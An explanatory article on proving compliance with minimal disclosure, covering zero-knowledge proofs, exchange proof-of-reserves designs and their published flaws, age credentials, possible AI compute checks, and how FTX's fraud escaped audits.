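# Proving Compliance While Disclosing Little: Crypto Exchange Reserves, Age Checks and AI Compute

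## What does it mean to prove compliance without opening the books?

Minimal-disclosure compliance means showing that you meet a rule while revealing as little as possible beyond that fact. Cryptographers developed most of its tools in the 1970s and 1980s, but the general public has encountered them only recently, mainly through crypto exchanges and phone wallets. Crypto exchanges, which hold digital coins for their customers, publish proofs that they have enough to repay everyone. Phone wallets let people prove their age without handing over an identity card. Some researchers now want to use the same tools to check how AI developers train their models.

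In each case, a checker needs one fact, but the records that establish it are private. An exchange's customers want to know whether it holds at least as much as it owes, but the evidence includes every customer's balance. A website needs to know whether a visitor is over 18, but the usual evidence is a document that also shows the visitor's name and date of birth. A regulator might one day need to know whether an AI training run stayed under a legal limit on computing. The developer could prove this by disclosing its code, training data and model, but these are what it least wants a rival to see.

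In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) call such cases "verification dilemmas", in which people either disclose far more than the question requires or forgo whatever depended on the answer. One of their examples is TargetSmart, a campaign data firm that gave its source code and client information to a prospective investor. According to TargetSmart's 2018 complaint, the investor represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material. The two firms had a non-disclosure agreement, but such an agreement can at best provide damages after a leak.

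### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3 and looks unrelated. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash works as a fingerprint. Someone who kept the hash of last year's ledger can check whether a ledger they are shown today is identical.

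A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. In the standard arrangement, which Slamanig (2025) describes in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, the signer keeps a secret key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. The signer computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. If a passport office signs "born 3 May 2010" and the bearer changes 2010 to 2000, Verify returns 0. If the office itself signed the wrong date, Verify would still return 1.

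A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that the owner cannot change the data later without detection. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box: the owner puts a note inside, hands over the box and keeps the key. A plain hash would not hide something like a birth date, because a century has only about 36,500 days and someone could hash them all to find the match. The owner therefore combines the data *m* with a random number *r* and publishes the commitment *c* = COM(*m*, *r*). To open the commitment, the owner reveals *m* and *r*.

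Some commitments can be added together without being opened. In a scheme by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the commitment to *m* is gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public numbers, r is a random number, and all multiplication is modulo a large prime. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. For balances of 5 and 7, with random numbers r and s, g⁵hʳ × g⁷hˢ = g¹²hʳ⁺ˢ. The owner can open this combined commitment to show that the total is 12 without revealing either balance.

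### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The statement is public, and so is a small program for checking it. Only the input to that program is secret. Bamberger and colleagues use the statement "77 is the product of two primes". The secret input is the pair 7 and 11, and the program tests that both numbers are prime and multiplies them. (Anyone can factor 77, so a real use would need a far larger number.)

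*zk-Agreements* (2025) describes a prover who shows that they know a secret *w* for which a program C returns C(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *x* is public. For an age check, *x* could be today's date and the passport office's public key, and *w* the signed date of birth. C verifies the signature and subtracts the date of birth from today's date to check the person's age.

Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. A story that Bamberger and colleagues adapt from the mathematician Ron Aharoni shows how a proof can be sound and still give nothing away. A man boasts to a mathematician that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. He looks at the tree, the mathematician secretly pulls off a handful of needles, and he looks again and announces only the difference between his two counts. If the handful could be anything from 1 to 100 needles,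 a bluffer would guess right one time in a hundred, and ten times in a row about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The mathematician can make a successful bluff as unlikely as she likes by asking for more rounds.

And all she ever hears is the size of her own handful, which she could have counted without him. The formal definition of zero knowledge generalises this: the checker could have generated everything she saw, with the same probabilities, without ever meeting the prover. (Cryptographers also require "completeness", which means only that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds.)

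One general method for digital records is to run the checking program on data that stays locked. Any program can be rewritten as a long sequence of one simple operation on pairs of bits. The prover locks each bit of the secret input in its own box, using a kind of commitment that supports that operation, and sends the boxes to the checker. The checker works through the program, combining boxes two at a time, until one box holds the program's answer. The prover then supplies the key to that box only, so the others stay locked. If the opened box contains a 1, the secret input passed the check.

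This method needs only one message, so a company can post a proof once for anybody to check at any time. However, the prover and checkers must first agree on a random value that they all trust. General methods also require a lot of computation, but Bamberger and colleagues point to constructions that need much less for particular jobs, such as proving that a number lies in a range or that a name is on a list.

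### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means showing some fields of a signed credential and hiding the rest. People sometimes call this "zero-knowledge", but it is simpler and doesn't require a zero-knowledge proof. The issuer, such as a passport office, can make a separate commitment to each field and sign the list of commitments. The holder then opens the field "over 18: yes" for a website (the relying party) and leaves the others closed.

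With the simpler design, though, the holder can show only what the issuer wrote. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder of a credential that contains just a birth date could prove "over 18" to one party and "over 21" to another. The simpler design also weakens privacy, because if the holder shows the same signature everywhere, two websites that compare records can recognise the same visitor. Slamanig treats protection against this, called unlinkability, as a separate property. Its strength depends on whether it holds against websites that pool their records, an issuer that watches, or an issuer and websites that collude. Even the strongest version hides a person only among those who could have shown the same attributes. For "over 18" that is most of the population, but showing a few more fields can narrow the group to a handful.

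### Four links

A valid proof does not by itself establish that anyone complied with a rule. That takes four things:

- True inputs: the data behind the proof match the facts.
- Full inclusion: the prover left out nothing that should count.
- A sound proof: neither the mathematics nor the software lets a false statement through.
- A checker who can act: somebody verifies the result and has the power to respond.

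Cryptography secures the soundness of the proof but does little else on its own. The browser company Brave similarly concludes in its 2025 post *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that zero-knowledge proofs for age checks cannot simply be "dropped in" and need a wider system around them.

Bamberger and colleagues state that a proof run on false data is meaningless. A commitment ties the prover to one dataset, but assurance that it is the right one has to come from auditors, existing records or perjury law. A signature can let the verifier rely on someone more trustworthy than the prover. An age check can use a passport office's signature, for example, but an exchange has no equivalent body to sign its customers' balances. Even a genuine credential can be used by the wrong person, as when a teenager borrows a parent's phone.

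Full inclusion is harder to prove, because a proof covers only the committed data. An exchange that deletes its largest creditor before committing can prove a correct total for everyone else. A Merkle sum tree partly addresses this by letting each customer check their own entry. In AI, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of training certifies that each update step ran on the committed data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). That proof would not reveal a second training run that the developer never committed to. Bamberger and colleagues discuss the same problem in trade-secret lawsuits, where a defendant might commit to its customer database. They add that the defendant should also give an assurance, which is an ordinary legal promise, that it has no other source of customer information.

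Cryptography is valuable here because it provides soundness, but only if the software does what the mathematics requires. Developers usually write the checking program as a "circuit", a set of equations that the secret input must satisfy, and they can easily leave one out. For example, a circuit meant to prove that a number is the product of two primes might multiply the two inputs but omit the test that they are prime. A prover could then enter 1 and 79 and "prove" that 79 is the product of two primes, although 79 is itself prime. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (2025) describes such under-constrained circuits as a critical class of bug.

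One such flaw entered Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, in May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A missing constraint let false values pass a multiplication check, and Hornby used it to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers fixed the flaw within days. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited it earlier, partly because it had survived years of expert scrutiny. They cannot confirm this cryptographically, because the privacy that hides honest payments would also hide forged ones. A regulator who relied on such a proof would face the same problem. Once a bug came to light, the earlier proofs would be weak evidence, and there might be no records to check instead.

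The Zcash developers responded by moving towards machine-checked mathematics. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* includes a formal verification of the whole circuit in the proof-checking language Lean. The auditors say this gives them high confidence in the circuit's soundness, but they warn that an absence of findings is not a guarantee. Zcash (2026) has since presented a new pool for private payments that runs a formally verified circuit. Verifying a circuit does not verify the code around it. In July 2026, *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) described a flaw in OpenVM, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. The flaw was in a supporting library, not the proof system itself, and it let a dishonest prover forge the result of one kind of check. OpenVM has fixed it.

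The value of a proof also depends on who checks it. Anyone can verify a public proof, but a customer who finds a fault can do little more than complain and withdraw money, while a supervisor can demand the underlying records. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes zero-knowledge audits of AI systems, treats the proof as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the system complies. Someone must also choose the statement to be proved. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Reserve's demand for "sufficient" reserves. A program can check this only after someone replaces "sufficient" with a formula, and choosing that formula is a policy decision even if it looks technical.

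### Secret evidence, and two public deployments

Bamberger and colleagues, a group of two law professors, two cryptographers (including Goldwasser) and an entrepreneur with a law degree, wrote mainly to persuade lawyers. Their argument is strongest where evidence is secret. American police use undisclosed software to investigate crimes. Defendants have a right to challenge the evidence against them, but publishing the software would help other suspects evade it. Judges often refuse defendants access to the software, and when they order disclosure, prosecutors sometimes drop the charges instead.

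In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a prototype that lets a defence expert verify police claims about a program while the program stays hidden. They worked from real cases in which police had used a modified version of peer-to-peer software. Bamberger and colleagues sketch a related use for forensic software, in which a regulator would sign the version it has approved and the laboratory would later prove that it ran that version. They count it as a benefit that the regulator would have to define exactly what it was approving.

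They also list drawbacks. Investigators who read a whole file sometimes find things they were not looking for, and a narrow proof removes that chance. Early commitments make honest mistakes harder to correct. Easy secrecy may also encourage people to hide what they would otherwise have disclosed.

Courts still decide these disputes under the "law enforcement privilege", a doctrine that lets police withhold their methods. In a later article, *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler, one of the two law professors, counts more than 1,100 federal opinions citing the doctrine over forty years. Wexler recommends a conventional remedy: judges should normally order disclosure when a protective order can match the safeguards the police themselves had used.

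So the courts offer little practical experience with such proofs, and neither does AI. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes researchers as only beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. Exchanges and age checks are the cases to study because companies and governments have put them into public use under regulatory pressure. Proofs of reserves spread after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers and regulators wanted to know what the surviving exchanges held. The European Union is rolling out age credentials in phone wallets in 2026, as regulators press websites to keep children away from adult material. Both systems have faced people with a reason to cheat, since some exchanges had shortfalls to hide and some teenagers wanted to get past the age checks.

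## How does an exchange prove that it can repay its customers?

An exchange is solvent if its assets are at least equal to its liabilities. To show this, it needs a proof of liabilities, which is evidence of what it owes its customers, and a proof of assets, which is evidence of the coins it controls. Comparing the two gives a proof of reserves. (Many papers say "proof of solvency" instead.)

An exchange's assets seem easier to prove than its debts, because a blockchain is a public ledger and anyone can look up how many coins an address holds. Several exchanges have published lists of their addresses as proof of their reserves. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that such a list omits what the exchange owes. An exchange with 20 coins can repay everyone if it owes 15, but not if it owes 30.

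### A tree that adds up the debts

Suppose an exchange owes Ann 5 coins, Ben 3, Cara 8 and Dan 4, for a total of 20. If it published that list, anyone could add up the balances and each customer could check their own, but they would also see everyone else's. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a Merkle sum tree instead. It commits the exchange to all the balances and their total, and lets each customer check their own entry.

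In this tree, each customer has a leaf containing their balance and a hash. The hash is a commitment, which the exchange computes from the balance, the customer's ID and a random number. The exchange then pairs the leaves and places a node above each pair, containing the sum of the two balances and a hash of the two balances and two hashes below. It pairs the new nodes in the same way until one node, the root, remains, and publishes the root.

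```
                 20
              /      \
          8              12
        /   \           /   \
    Ann 5   Ben 3   Cara 8   Dan 4
```

To check her entry, Cara downloads her random number, Dan's leaf (without his name) and the node above Ann and Ben. She then rebuilds her path to the root:

1. She hashes her balance of 8 with her ID and random number, which gives her own leaf.
2. She adds Dan's 4 to get 12, and computes the hash of the node above the two of them.
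3. She adds the other pair's 8 to get 20, and computes the hash of the root.

If her total and hash match the published root, her 8 coins are counted in the exchange's total of 20. The path grows slowly with the number of customers. With a million customers, Cara would need about 20 steps.

She has also learned that somebody has exactly 4 coins and that two other people have 8 between them. One path reveals little, but someone who opens many accounts can collect many paths. The published total is sensitive too. Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) note in *Provisions* that regular proofs would show competitors exactly how an exchange's holdings change.

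A worse problem is that the exchange can invent a fifth customer with a balance of minus 8 and pair this account with Cara's. Their node then sums to 0, the node that joins it to Dan's leaf sums to 4, and the root falls from 20 to 12. Ann, Ben and Dan see only zeros and positive numbers on their paths, so their checks pass. Only Cara would see the minus 8. A dishonest exchange would therefore pair the fake account with a customer who hasn't logged in for years, and could then look solvent with 12 coins.

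### Proving the total without showing the balances

A zero-knowledge version deals with both problems. The exchange commits to the balances, then proves that they add up to the stated total and that none is negative. Customers still have to check that their own balance is among those committed.

Dagher and colleagues published the first full design of this kind, Provisions, in 2015. The exchange makes a Pedersen commitment to each balance, then multiplies the commitments together to get a commitment to the total, which nobody else sees. The arithmetic behind these commitments wraps round like a clock, so a balance of minus 8 is indistinguishable from an enormous positive one. The exchange therefore also proves that every balance fits into 51 binary digits, which is enough for all the bitcoin that can ever exist but far too few for a negative balance. To do this it commits separately to every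 digit of every balance, so the proofs are very large.

In 2020 Konstantinos Chalkias and co-authors proposed DAPOL, which uses Maxwell's tree but replaces the readable sums with Pedersen commitments. Each customer receives their own path and proofs that the hidden amounts on it are not negative. DAPOL and its 2021 successor, DAPOL+, also scatter customers through a mostly empty tree, so that a path doesn't reveal how many customers there are. Deng and Clark's *Xiezhi* counts DAPOL+ among the many designs that cover only liabilities.

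These designs had little effect on large exchanges until FTX collapsed. On 19 November 2022 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a post on how exchanges could prove solvency, with contributions from Binance, Coinbase and Kraken. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin, Coinbase, Kraken, Binance promote trustless CEXs*, Buterin thought Maxwell's tree was about as good as a proof of liabilities could be, except for its privacy. To fix that, he suggested a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that a computation of almost any size ran correctly. The exchange would put all customer balances in a tree and publish one proof that they add up and that none is negative.

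Binance adopted a version of this in February 2023. Its system from three months earlier was weaker than Maxwell's because, to protect privacy, it hashed the balances without adding them up. Customers could confirm that they were in the tree, but not that the balances in it added up to the total Binance had published. In the new version, Binance publishes the total for each coin and proves that the balances add up to it, using a circuit that processes customers in batches of 864.

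The weak point of Groth16, the proof system Binance used, was its setup. Groth16 needs one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The keys come from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge a proof of a false statement. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret and then destroy it. Forgery is impossible as long as at least one of them destroys their secret. At launch Binance acknowledged that the security of its system "relies heavily" on the setup, and said that it was working on a decentralised one. *Proof of Reserves from Polynomial Commitment*, later posted on the forum of BNB Chain, a blockchain that Binance launched, called a new ceremony "challenging in practice" and proposed a different system that could reuse ceremonies other people had already held.

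As of March 2025, the instructions in Binance's public code repository, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023), still had the operator generate the keys with a single command. If Binance ran that command alone, its customers have to trust that it threw away the means to forge its own proof.

OKX, another large exchange, avoided this problem with proofs based on zk-STARKs, which it announced in April 2023 (OKX 2023). zk-STARKs rely on hash functions and public randomness, so they need no secret setup. The proofs are large, but size matters less for an exchange than for many other users of zero-knowledge proofs. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a few megabytes are fine when customers check the proofs on their own computers rather than on a blockchain.

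OKX later shrank its proofs with recursion, in which one proof shows that several others are valid. In *PoRv2*, Obici describes how the security firm OtterSec adapted the OKX method for a smaller exchange, Backpack. OtterSec's program makes a proof for every 512 accounts, then a proof that each group of eight proofs is valid, and so on until one proof remains.

| Design | What outsiders still learn | Secret setup | Cost |
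|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell's tree | The total, and some balances without names | None | Ordinary hashing |
| Provisions | The number of accounts, and that assets cover liabilities | None | Dagher and colleagues: a few hours on one machine and up to 20 GB for 2 million customers |
| DAPOL+ | Very little | None | Grows with the number of customers, but each one checks a single path |
| Binance's zk-SNARK | The total for each coin | Yes | Binance: two hours on 1,000 servers, or about $1,000 |
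| OKX's zk-STARK | The total for each coin | None | OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*: a proof of about 500 KB, down from 1.2 GB |
| Backpack's version | The total for each coin | None | Obici: eight minutes on a laptop for 750,000 customers |

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Some researchers think the larger obstacle is that ordinary customers cannot understand these proofs. In *LPOR*, Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) propose splitting every balance into standard pieces and publishing the whole list. A customer with 3.12 bitcoin would have three entries of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01, each under a code that only the customer and the exchange can connect to the account. No piece can be negative, and anyone can add up the list. The list takes up about 5 GB for 10 million customers. Kim and colleagues accept that this gives weaker privacy than a zero-knowledge proof.

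### Customers who borrow

The rule that no balance may be negative is too strict for many real exchanges, because they lend coins to their customers. Binance gives the example of Alice, who deposits 10,000 BUSD (a coin worth one dollar) and borrows 2 BNB (Binance's own coin) when each is worth 1,000 BUSD. She sells 1 BNB to Bob, so she now has 11,000 BUSD and 1 BNB, and owes 2 BNB. Her net BNB balance is minus 1, but her account is still worth 10,000 BUSD overall.

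Binance's circuit therefore allows negative balances in single coins. It requires only that the total value of each customer's coins, at current prices, is at least what the customer owes. This is reasonable, but it weakens the proof. Alice's minus 1 BNB and Bob's plus 1 BNB add up to zero, so on a net count the exchange owes no BNB. But if Bob asks to withdraw his coin and the exchange holds no BNB, it can pay him only once Alice repays her loan or the exchange sells her collateral.

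A dishonest exchange can exploit this with invented customers. ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* reports a scenario from Enrico Bottazzi, a researcher at Privacy Scaling Explorations. Suppose a fake account holds a rarely traded token with a listed value of $1 million and owes $900,000 in bitcoin. The account passes because its net worth is positive, and it cuts the bitcoin that the exchange appears to owe by $900,000. The exchange must hold the matching tokens, but it might get very little for them if it sold them all at once. Real customers who wanted their bitcoin back would then find some of it missing.

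Binance has since changed its circuit to record what each customer has pledged as collateral. Binance's *Proof of Reserves (PoR) Verification System Upgrade* (October 2024) announced that the system also applies a "haircut", counting hard-to-sell collateral at less than its listed price. This makes the attack more expensive, but someone still has to choose the size of each haircut, and no proof can show that the choice was sensible.

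The prices also come from outside the proof. Obici's program shows users the prices the exchange entered, with an instruction to compare them with market prices on that date. If the exchange enters ten times the true price for a token, a customer who owes more than they own can appear to be in credit.

### Flaws in published and deployed schemes

On 14 February 2023, four days after Binance launched its zk-SNARK system, the security company Hacken published a critical flaw in the circuit. Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*, explain that the circuit carries running totals from one batch of customers to the next. For each coin it packs three numbers into one and hashes the result:

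TotalEquity × 2¹²⁸ + TotalDebt × 2⁶⁴ + BasePrice

TotalEquity is what customers hold, TotalDebt is what they owe and BasePrice is the coin's price. The formula in effect writes these three numbers side by side, with a fixed number of digits reserved for each. This works only if each number fits in its reserved digits, and the circuit checked that for TotalEquity and TotalDebt but not for BasePrice.

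For example, if each number gets three decimal digits, a debt of 2 and a price of 3 combine into 2,003, and so do a debt of 1 and a price of 1,003. Both pairs have the same hash, so the next batch of customers accepts either.

An exchange could therefore have inserted a batch of fake customers with huge debts, raised a coin's price so high that a single coin covered those debts, and returned the price to normal before the next batch. The fake debts would have lowered the total it appeared to owe, and no published figure would have looked wrong. Hacken built a working demonstration of this attack, and Binance accepted Hacken's fix. Ciattaglia and colleagues conclude that nobody can confirm the proofs from before the fix. Zcash faced the same problem in 2026, after Hornby found the flaw in its Orchard circuit.

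*Summa Review* (0xkarl98, 0xpanicError and colleagues, 2024) lists four high-severity flaws in Summa, an open-source system for exchanges, including a related mistake in how it handles usernames. Summa turns usernames into numbers, and since its arithmetic also wraps round, two long usernames could become the same number. If both customers had the same balance, the exchange could show them the same record and leave one of them out of the total. Another flaw let someone who intercepted a customer's check tell whether that customer held a particular token.

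The disguised negative balance, the absurd price and the overlong username are all numbers too large for the space the system allows them. A simple range check fixes each problem, but it is easy to forget to add one.

Older systems had more basic faults. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs of liabilities incorrectly. Some used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, or cut their hashes to 8 bytes. An ordinary computer can make the few billion attempts needed, on average, to find two inputs with the same 8-byte hash. An exchange could use such a pair to make one leaf serve two customers. Others did not guarantee that each customer's ID was unique, which would let an exchange do the same without finding such a pair.

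Chalkias and colleagues also found "lack of data binding", which means that the hashes fail to fix all the numbers that customers rely on. The four-customer tree shows how serious this can be. In the tree described earlier, each node's hash covers both of the balances below it. Dagher and colleagues describe Maxwell's original a little differently: the hash covers the sum of the two balances, but not each balance separately. With that version, the exchange can publish a total of 8 where it should be 20 by telling each customer a different story:

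| Customer | Own balance | What the exchange says the neighbour has | What it says the other pair has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Cara | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Every hash matches and no number is negative, so the fraud succeeds even if all four customers check. If the hash covers both balances, the exchange has to show Cara and Dan the same pair of numbers, so the fraud fails.

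The exchange can also cheat with correctly built trees by showing different roots to different customers. It could put Ann and Ben in one tree and Cara and Dan in another, and tell each group that theirs is the only tree. Ciattaglia and colleagues noticed that Binance's customers received the root in a file they downloaded from Binance and had no independent copy to compare it with. They recommended publishing the root on a blockchain, where everyone sees the same value.

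A customer who finds a mistake cannot prove it to anyone else. Customers log in with a password and don't sign their trades cryptographically, so the exchange's database is the only record of what it owes them. Dagher and colleagues think cryptography cannot solve this. They add that a customer with a grudge could falsely claim to be missing from the tree, and outsiders could not tell who was lying.

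### Showing which coins the exchange controls

On the asset side, the exchange has to show that it can spend the coins it claims. Every blockchain address has a secret key, and whoever knows it can move the coins held there. Publishing an address shows only that the coins exist, because an exchange could list a stranger's address.

One way to demonstrate control is to move the coins. In 2011 Mt. Gox, then the best-known bitcoin exchange, transferred 424,242 bitcoins to an address that it had announced beforehand. This revealed the size of its business and which addresses it used, and Dagher and colleagues report that it never repeated the exercise. (It later went bankrupt after losing more than $450 million of customers' assets.)

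Signing a message with each address's key is cheaper. In *Don't Trust, Verify the Proof-of-Reserves*, Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Sweden, ran the software OKX provides for checking its signatures and found that it worked. But the signed message is only "I am an OKX address", with nothing to show when it was signed. The signature could be years old, and the exchange might have lost the key since. Monperrus recommends adding something to the message that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of a recent block of transactions.

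A third method, which *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) summarises, is to sign a transaction that would spend all the exchange's coins but contains one deliberately invalid input. The signatures show that the exchange could spend the coins, and the invalid input prevents the transaction from ever taking effect.

All these methods reveal the exchange's addresses and require its keys, most of which a careful exchange keeps offline, in cold storage. Buterin described signing even one extra message from cold storage as "an expensive operation". He suggested that exchanges could prove control of a few addresses once and keep using them, or prove control of a random sample.

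Provisions and Xiezhi let an exchange hide which addresses are its own. Xiezhi, which Deng and Clark designed, works roughly as follows. The exchange publishes a list of addresses, most of which belong to other people. Suppose there are five, holding 10, 7, 6, 15 and 4 coins, and the exchange has the keys to the second and fourth and owes its customers 20 coins. It commits to the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 without revealing them. For each address, it proves that either the digit is 0, or the digit is 1 and it knows the key. It then multiplies each balance by its digit and adds the results to get 7 + 15 = 22. Finally, it proves that this total is at least 20, without revealing the total or which two addresses it controls.

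Bitcoin and Ethereum keys use an elliptic curve, secp256k1, that doesn't suit the shortest kinds of proof. Deng and Clark report that an earlier system, IZPR, needs days to prove ownership within a list of 6,000 keys. Xiezhi takes a few minutes, although checking the proof takes a few minutes too. The exchange can reuse this proof of ownership until it changes its keys. The proof of liabilities is less than 10 KB and takes under 8 milliseconds to check, however many customers there are. Unlike Provisions, Xiezhi relies on a setup ceremony, but it can share one with other systems, and only one participant in the ceremony has to be honest.

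Neither system works for every address. The proofs need an address's public key, but many Bitcoin addresses reveal only a hash of that key until their owner first spends from them. In 2015 about 1.3 million addresses held more than 0.01 bitcoin, but Dagher and colleagues counted only about 431,000 of them that had ever sent bitcoin. The systems also can't handle addresses that need signatures from several keys, a common safeguard for large holdings.

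Binance, OKX and Backpack publish their wallet addresses, so their holdings are public. Their zero-knowledge proofs cover only the liabilities, which keeps customers' balances private.

Some assets, such as dollars, have no key, so an exchange that holds them for customers has to rely on its bank or an auditor to confirm the balance, as Buterin acknowledged.

### Why control is not ownership

Suppose the exchange that owes its four customers 20 coins has lost funds and has only 12 left. On Monday it borrows 8 coins from a friend. On Tuesday it publishes a proof of reserves with 20 coins on each side, and on Wednesday it returns the loan. Every step of the proof is sound, since the exchange did control 20 coins on Tuesday and did owe its customers 20. But it also owed its friend 8, and the tree left out this debt because the friend is not a customer.

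An exchange may also have a longer loan with its coins pledged as collateral, which gives the lender a claim on them if the exchange fails to repay. Jump Crypto (2022) gives this as one reason why a proof of reserves does not show that the whole company is solvent. Other debts, such as salaries, don't appear in the tree either.

Dagher and colleagues explain that moving all the coins to a single address doesn't stop an exchange from using borrowed ones. A lender would be reluctant to hand over its coins completely, but the exchange and the lender can split the key so that neither can spend the coins alone. From outside, the address looks like any other.

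Cryptography can do more to detect exchanges that lend to each other. If two exchanges publish their addresses at the same time, anyone can check whether an address appears on both lists. Hiding the addresses prevents this check, so Dagher and colleagues add an optional step to restore it. For each address it owns, the exchange publishes a code that depends on the address's secret key but cannot be traced back to the address. Two exchanges that used the same address would publish the same code. This step makes the proof of assets about 80% larger and slower to produce, and reveals how many addresses the exchange has.

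The exchanges also have to prove their reserves at the same time, or they could move the same coins from one to another between proofs. Dagher and colleagues suggest that they all use the same block of the blockchain. Buterin would ideally have exchanges publish a new proof after every block, or failing that, on a fixed schedule, such as 14:00 UTC every Tuesday. But with a fixed schedule, a dishonest exchange knows exactly when it needs to have the coins. It could borrow them from a lender that isn't an exchange, and because that lender publishes no proof, the coins wouldn't show up twice.

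## Would proof of reserves have exposed FTX, and what has it missed since?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, its co-founder and chief executive, in 2024, he found that customers had lost $8 billion, according to Finextra's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. The news site Unchained reports that the team that ran FTX in bankruptcy estimated the company owed customers $8.7 billion when it filed, including more than $6.4 billion of misappropriated currency and stablecoins (coins designed to stay worth one dollar).

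### How the money left FTX

The money went to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also co-founded and in which he held a 90% stake. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, set out the details in a civil suit, *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022).

FTX had no suitable bank accounts when it launched in 2019, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a subsidiary, North Dimension. Alameda's staff entered the amounts in FTX's ledger by hand. Customers saw their deposits when they logged in, but Alameda held the money and could spend it. Around August 2020, FTX opened its own bank accounts for customers' money but left the earlier deposits with Alameda.

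Alameda could also borrow from the exchange almost without limit. An "allow negative flag" in FTX's code let Alameda's account keep trading after its funds ran out. Alameda once reached its borrowing limit, and Bankman-Fried had staff raise it, eventually to many tens of billions of dollars. According to the *Complaint* (2022) in a parallel suit by the SEC, the US securities regulator, no other customer could hold a negative balance. FTX also exempted Alameda from the automatic sale of holdings that other customers faced when their collateral fell too low.

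By mid-2022, FTX's ledger showed that Alameda owed the exchange about $8 billion in ordinary currency. FTX executives moved the debt to a customer account with no visible link to Alameda, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account".

The two complaints contain allegations, but a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts. *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, by the prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, likewise describes altered code that let Alameda withdraw effectively unlimited amounts.

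### The auditors who missed it

FTX had conventional audits throughout this period. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) reviewed them for the bankruptcy court, drawing on work by lawyers and accountants for the FTX estate. It does not name the two main audit firms.

One firm audited the main company, FTX Trading, for 2019, 2020 and 2021. It identified the mixing of customers' money with the company's own as a significant fraud risk, but failed to look into many unusual transactions that would have revealed such mixing. Alameda also owed FTX Trading $1.2 billion, and the firm checked this debt only by asking Bankman-Fried to confirm it.

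Another firm gave clean opinions on FTX's separate US exchange for 2020 and 2021. For the 2021 audit, the firm planned four tests of the $200 million or more that the exchange owed to customers, but completed only one. FTX dismissed the firm in September 2022, after the firm had drafted letters describing the lack of internal controls.

The SEC (2024) took action against the audit firm Prager Metis over two audit reports on FTX that the firm issued between February 2021 and April 2022. Both reports stated that the audits met professional standards. The SEC alleged that they did not, most seriously because Prager Metis failed to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations* quotes an assessment that the audit team "collectively lacked the competence, experience and knowledge" required. Prager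 Metis paid a $745,000 penalty in the FTX case without admitting or denying the findings.

Unlike customers, auditors can demand bank statements and contracts. This achieved little at FTX because the auditors took the chief executive's word on the debts that mattered most.

### What a sound proof would have shown

Whether a proof of reserves would have done better depends on how it treats customers who borrow. In an example with invented round numbers, customers of an exchange structured like FTX have deposited $10 billion, Alameda has borrowed $8 billion of it, and $2 billion is left. Alameda has posted $9 billion worth of FTT, a token that FTX created, as collateral.

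| Rule for borrowers | Asset | Owed to customers | Held | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative balances | Dollars | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| No negative balances | FTT | $9 billion | $9 billion | 100% |
| Loans offset at listed prices | Dollars | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| Loans offset at listed prices | FTT | $9 billion | $9 billion | 100% |

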